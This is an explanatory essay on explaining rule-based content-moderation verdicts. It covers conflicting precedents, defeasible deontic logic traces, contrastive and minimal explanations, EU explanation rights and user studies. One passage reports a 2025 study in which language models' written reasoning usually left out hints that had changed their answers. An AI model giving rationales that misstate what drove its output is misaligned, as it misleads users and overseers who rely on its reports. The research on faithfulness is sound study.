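If reviewers settle cases like these one at a time, similar posts may still get different verdicts. Courts in common-law countries reduce this risk by treating earlier decisions as precedents, but precedents can conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one earlier case requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires one for the defendant.

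Ilaria Canavotto works out what such precedents still require in a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), which Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues edited. Each precedent consists of the factors on both sides, the outcome and the reason for it. The decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors that were present. Applied to moderation, two precedents and a new case might look like this:

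| Image | Factors for publishing | Factors for removal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | news, public event | graphic | publish | news |
| Second precedent | news | graphic, identifiable victim | remove | graphic |
| New case | news, public event | graphic, identifiable victim | open | |

The first precedent ranks "news" above "graphic" and the second does the opposite. The usual model of precedent requires each new decision to keep the whole set consistent, which is no longer possible. Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision need only avoid adding an inconsistency. In the new case, the reviewer may publish or remove the image, but the reason must include the factor that the opposing precedent lacked, which is "public event" for publishing and "identifiable victim" for removal. Removing the image merely because it is graphic would rank "graphic"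 above "news" and "public event" combined, which would add a conflict with the first precedent that the second didn't already create.

Canavotto proves that a permitted decision always exists and that a decision-maker never faces contradictory obligations. A precedent supports an outcome if its reason is also present in the new case and the new case has no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. If the precedents support only one outcome, that outcome is obligatory. If they support both or neither, the decision-maker may choose.

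This freedom is a serious weakness for a platform. Both precedents apply to an image whose only factors are "news" and "graphic", so reviewers could publish it on Monday and remove an identical copy on Tuesday without breaking the rule. Canavotto's model prevents contradictory obligations but doesn't ensure that similar cases get the same verdict. Someone with authority has to overrule one of the precedents to ensure that.

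Software can also apply precedents directly. In *Case as Judge* (2026), the system retrieves stored cases that resemble a new post, and each sufficiently similar case casts one vote according to its label. Moderators can change the policy by relabelling cases, without retraining a model. However, the vote doesn't take into account the reasons behind each label, so several sober news photographs could outvote the one stored case that is the relevant precedent because of its celebratory caption.

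The main objection to binding precedents is that reviewers make mistakes, and a binding mistake spreads to every similar case. How far a decision should bind therefore depends on why the system escalated. A manager's approval of a 450-dollar refund covers only that refund, and a finding that one caption is sarcastic covers only that post and exact copies of it. A decision that r2 outranks r1 should bind all later cases, but only if the person who made it has authority over the policy. The engine should then store the decision as a dated line in the ranking. Judgements about vague terms such as "celebratory" should guide later decisions without binding them. Reviewers should see earlier decisions on similar captions and give a reason if they depart from them, so that the policy's author can find the disagreements and clarify the rule.

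## Explaining a verdict that rests on overridable rules

The image policy denies a graphic news photograph whose caption celebrates the violence. The person who posted it will want to know why. The engine had to examine the rules on both sides to reach the verdict, so its proof contains much of the answer. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* has convenient labels for recording it. A rule is applicable if the theory proves all its conditions, discarded if the theory refutes at least one of them, and defeated if a stronger applicable rule has the opposite conclusion. With the facts "graphic", "news" and "celebratory", the full trace is:

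| Rule | Conclusion | Conditions that hold | Opposed by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | forbidden | graphic | r2 | applicable, defeated by r2 |
| r2 | permitted | graphic, news | r1, r3 | applicable, defeated by r3 |
| r3 | forbidden | graphic, news, celebratory | r2 | applicable, not defeated |

Nothing defeats r3, so the theory proves O ¬publish and the engine returns deny.

The engine has to save this trace when it decides, because the conclusions don't contain it. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic that outputs a list of statements tagged as provable or not provable. If "P publish" were tagged as not provable, the tag would not show whether a permission applied but was overridden or whether no permission applied at all.

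Few users could make sense of the table. A version for the person who posted the photograph might read:

> We did not publish your photograph because it is graphic and its caption celebrates the violence. We accept that your post is news reporting, where we normally allow graphic images, and we would have published the photograph with a caption that did not celebrate the violence. Software assessed the caption. If you think the assessment is wrong, you can appeal and tell us what you meant.

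This message leaves out r1, which would have added nothing, and explains why the news exception didn't help. It also gives the change that would have reversed the verdict. An engine can find such changes by removing one fact at a time and applying the rules again:

| Change | What happens to the rules | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The caption doesn't celebrate the violence | r3 no longer applies, and r2 defeats r1 | allow |
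| The post is not news reporting | r2 and r3 no longer apply, and r1 stands | deny |
| The image is not graphic | no rule applies | allow, if the platform allows whatever no rule forbids |

Some verdicts change only if several facts change together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts. Telling people what would reverse a verdict can also help them evade a rule. This is harmless for r3, because the platform wants sober captions. But a shop that explains a denial with "we would have refunded 75 dollars" may teach a fraudster to split one claim into several.

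### Which reasons to include

A proof shows that a conclusion follows, but it may contain irrelevant steps, and someone without training in logic may not understand it. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) therefore distinguishes justifying a conclusion from explaining it. Its calculus builds arguments that list their reasons, and a relevance rule removes any argument that includes an unnecessary reason. If "graphic" and r1 are enough to derive a prohibition, the relevance rule removes any argument for it that also cites the rule about warning screens. Van Berkel proves that the pruned system supports the same obligations as the full one.

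The test for spare reasons treats each stored fact as a unit. If an engine stores "graphic news photograph from a verified account" as one fact, every explanation will mention the verified account, even if no rule depends on it. Storing the facts separately avoids this.

Minimality can also mislead when rules have exceptions. The smallest set of reasons that proves the prohibition on the celebratory post is "graphic" and r1, but this explanation is wrong because r1 is overridden once the engine considers that the post is news. *Stable Normative Explanations* looks for explanations that remain valid when someone adds new facts. Here, "graphic" and "celebratory" together are such an explanation under r1 to r3. r1 forbids the post if it isn't news and r3 forbids it if it is, so the person who posted it gains nothing by proving that it is news. They may still want to hear that the platform considered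 the exception, so the best message for a user can be longer than the smallest stable explanation.

A verdict can also have several independent explanations. Suppose the photograph shows an identifiable private person who has not consented, and the privacy ban, r4, outranks r2. The caption and the missing consent are then each enough for a denial. A user told only about the caption will change it, repost the photograph and be denied again. *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems* (Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, DEON 2025) calls the set of all minimal explanations the complete explanation. A platform should give the complete explanation whenever it tells users how to fix a post.

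The trace also doesn't show why r3 outranks r2. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) addresses this by linking norms to principles. It defines an explanation as containing the norms behind a conclusion, the principles behind those norms, the same information for an argument that defends the conclusion, and the ranking of the principles. For r3, the principle might be respect for victims. Read strictly, the definition leaves out the losing norm, so the explanation would not include r2 or the public's interest in news. The paper presents the definition as an outline of the basic elements, and an engine with the trace can easily add the losing side.

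### Erase or retain?

People often ask why one thing is required rather than another. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent study such contrastive questions in a logic that ranks possible situations from better to worse. In their main example, three norms apply to a company that holds personal data:

- The company must process the data lawfully.
- If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase them.
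- If it has processed the data lawfully, it must retain them, under an agreement with the customer.

Suppose the company has processed the data unlawfully. The natural explanation of its duty to erase them is that it processed them unlawfully and a norm requires unlawfully processed data to be erased. The standard version of the logic can't produce this explanation, because it applies a conditional duty only if the condition is settled, meaning that nothing can change it. Treating the unlawful processing as settled creates a worse problem, because the company's duties then contradict one another and every other duty follows. The duty to process the data lawfully, together with the settled fact that the company did not, would then explain the duty to erase, but it would equally explain any unrelated duty, such as a duty to repaint the office.

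Ciabattoni and colleagues solve the problem with a second kind of obligation, which an ordinary known fact can trigger. The fact must be true but not inevitable, and the obligation must be possible both to fulfil and to violate. The explanation then consists of the norm, the fact and three statements about what is possible. A customer needs only the norm and the fact, so an explanation that is minimal in the logic may still need editing.

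The contrastive explanation is that the company must erase the data, rather than being allowed to retain them, because it processed them unlawfully rather than lawfully. In general, "C rather than D" explains why A is obligatory rather than B permitted if:

1. C is true and makes A obligatory.
2. A and B cannot both happen.
3. B is permitted given D.
4. Either D is not known to be true, or C is a more specific case of D.

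In the data example, D is lawful processing, which didn't happen. In the image policy, D is "graphic news photograph", which is true of the post, but C is more specific because it adds the celebratory caption. Ciabattoni and colleagues illustrate specificity with Austrian traffic law, which bans vehicles longer than 12 metres but allows up to 500 millimetres more for aerodynamic devices.

The definition fails when one norm outranks another without being more specific. For example, neither the privacy ban nor the news exception covers a special case of the other, so the definition can't explain why the ban defeated the exception. The trace records the reason in the line r4 > r2.

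### Explaining an undecided case

Van Berkel considers Joan, who ought to return Maxwell's hammer and ought to prevent harm, but can't do both. The theory supports two positions, one in which the duty to return the hammer applies and makes the duty to prevent harm inapplicable, and one in which the reverse is true. Each position can be defended against every objection to it, so either could seem like a full explanation of what Joan must do. Presenting only one would hide the dilemma. Both positions support the weaker conclusion that Joan must do one or the other, but for different reasons.

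The same risk exists in Ciabattoni and colleagues' system, which has no priorities for resolving such conflicts. If a tax law required the company to retain the data it had processed unlawfully, the system would derive both a duty to erase the data and a duty to retain it, each with its own explanation. An engine should therefore check whether it can also explain the opposite conclusion before it sends an explanation.

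If it can, the explanation should describe the conflict and name whoever will resolve it. With r1 and r2 unranked, the message about a sober news photograph could be:

> Our rules forbid graphic images and permit graphic news reporting. Your photograph falls under both rules, and we have not yet decided which one prevails. Our policy team will decide by Friday.

It would be wrong to tell this person that the post broke the rules. If a fact is missing, the message should identify it and give the deadline, and if no rule covers the case, the message should state that.

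### What the law requires

Three EU laws give people a right to some explanation of an automated decision:

| Law | What the person must receive | What a trace supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | the restriction, the facts, the ground and why it applies, the use of automation, ways to appeal | the facts, the rule and how it applied | the scope and duration of the restriction, how the platform found the post, ways to appeal |
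| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | the data used, the rules, and what change would have altered the result | a concise form, and the logic behind any score |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | the role of the engine and the main reasons | the part that people played |

The DSA's list, as reprinted by Prighter, includes the territory and duration of the restriction where relevant, and whether software detected the content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement of reasons as a tool for understanding and possibly challenging moderation decisions. Article 17 doesn't expressly require a platform to explain why an exception didn't apply. But the statement must be specific enough for the user to seek redress effectively, and someone who thinks the news exception protects them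 will struggle to write a good appeal without that explanation.

The leading case on the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by suggesting her credit was very good.

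The court held that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how such a decision came about. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

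A raw trace of a hundred rules would therefore fail the court's test, even though it is complete and accurate. A short message that gives the decisive facts and the change that would reverse the verdict comes close to what the court suggested. Under the judgment, a company that considers its scoring method a trade secret must still disclose the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The right to an explanation covers decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which would rarely include a single denied post.

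Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further in one respect. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that it covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output, and that the organisation using the system must explain them. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which do not include ordinary content moderation.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendments postponed only certain parts. Article 86 is not one of them, so the right it grants already exists formally. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to the listed uses until December 2027. The European Union's amending regulation also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though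 systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Together, these provisions mean that few people, if any, could rely on Article 86 today.

### Are rule-based verdicts explainable?

Supporters of logic engines often claim that the engines' verdicts are explainable and a language model's are not. This is true of the step from facts to verdict, because the engine's trace records the computation that produced the verdict rather than an explanation made up afterwards.

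But people often dispute the facts. In the Nigerian church case, a trace would contain only the entry "celebratory: true", which is the point that divided the Oversight Board. If a classifier supplied that fact, the trace doesn't show how the classifier reached it, so the verdict can be explained only as well as the classifier's output can.

An engine can make a fact supplied by a classifier easier to contest by recording which classifier supplied it, the definition it applied, its confidence and the words it assessed. This record doesn't explain how the classifier reached its answer, but the user can see what to dispute.

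A trace can also leave out a pattern that matters to a court. Ciabattoni and colleagues use a 2019 case in which Austria challenged Germany's road toll. Highway users had to pay, but owners of cars registered in Germany received a matching tax benefit. The trace for any driver would include only where the car was registered. But most owners of cars registered in Germany are German, and most other owners are not. With those two generalisations added to the logic, it follows that normally only foreigners must pay, and nationality becomes part of the contrastive explanation. The court found indirect discrimination.

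### Rationales written by a model

A language model can write a reason for its finding that a caption celebrates violence. That reason will usually be easier to read than a trace, but it may not describe what produced the finding.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39 per cent, so most of the time the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer. Both models are now old, and exam questions are not moderation decisions, so the rates may differ for a current judge.

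The experiments on wording point to the same problem in judges, because a rationale that discusses only the post can't fully explain a verdict that also depends on how the instructions are phrased. The written reasoning can still influence the verdict, since Yorke's judge gave different results without it.

An engineer can test a particular rationale. If it cites the phrase "well deserved" in the caption as the reason for the finding, the engineer can delete the phrase and run the model again several times, since verdicts also vary by chance. If the finding hardly ever changes, the phrase probably wasn't decisive. A reviewer can still treat an unfaithful rationale as an argument and check whether the phrase is in the caption and meets the policy's definition. Reddit's defensibility audit similarly checks whether the rules support a decision, whatever caused it. But a platform shouldn't present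 an unfaithful rationale to users as the cause of the verdict.

### Do explanations help people?

Even an accurate explanation may not help people make better decisions. In 2021, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues used a simulated system that advised on insulin doses to compare explanations that gave rules, explanations that gave examples, and no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Neither kind of explanation improved their decisions, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. This is a particular concern for appeals, where an explanation should help someone notice a mistake.

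Contrastive explanations are not always easier to understand either. In a 2009 experiment with more than 200 people, Brian Lim and colleagues explained either why a system had behaved as it did or why it had not behaved differently. People who were told why it had acted understood the system better than those who were told why it had not. A platform should therefore test its wording on users before assuming that answers to "why not" questions help, even though logicians have good reasons to study those questions. The message about the celebratory caption gives the reason for the denial first and then the failed exception, which seems the safer order.

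The evidence from moderation is more encouraging. In 2019, Shagun Jhaver and colleagues analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators. The study was observational, so communities that explain their removals may also differ in other ways. It also measured compliance with the rules, which does not help someone whose post was wrongly removed.

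In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues looked more closely at contesting decisions, using an imagined loan application with 267 participants. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. These are perceptions, however, and a person can feel well informed by an explanation that contains an error. A more direct test would give people explanations of verdicts about their own posts, including some verdicts based on a fact the software got wrong, and measure how often they appeal the wrong verdicts and accept the right ones.
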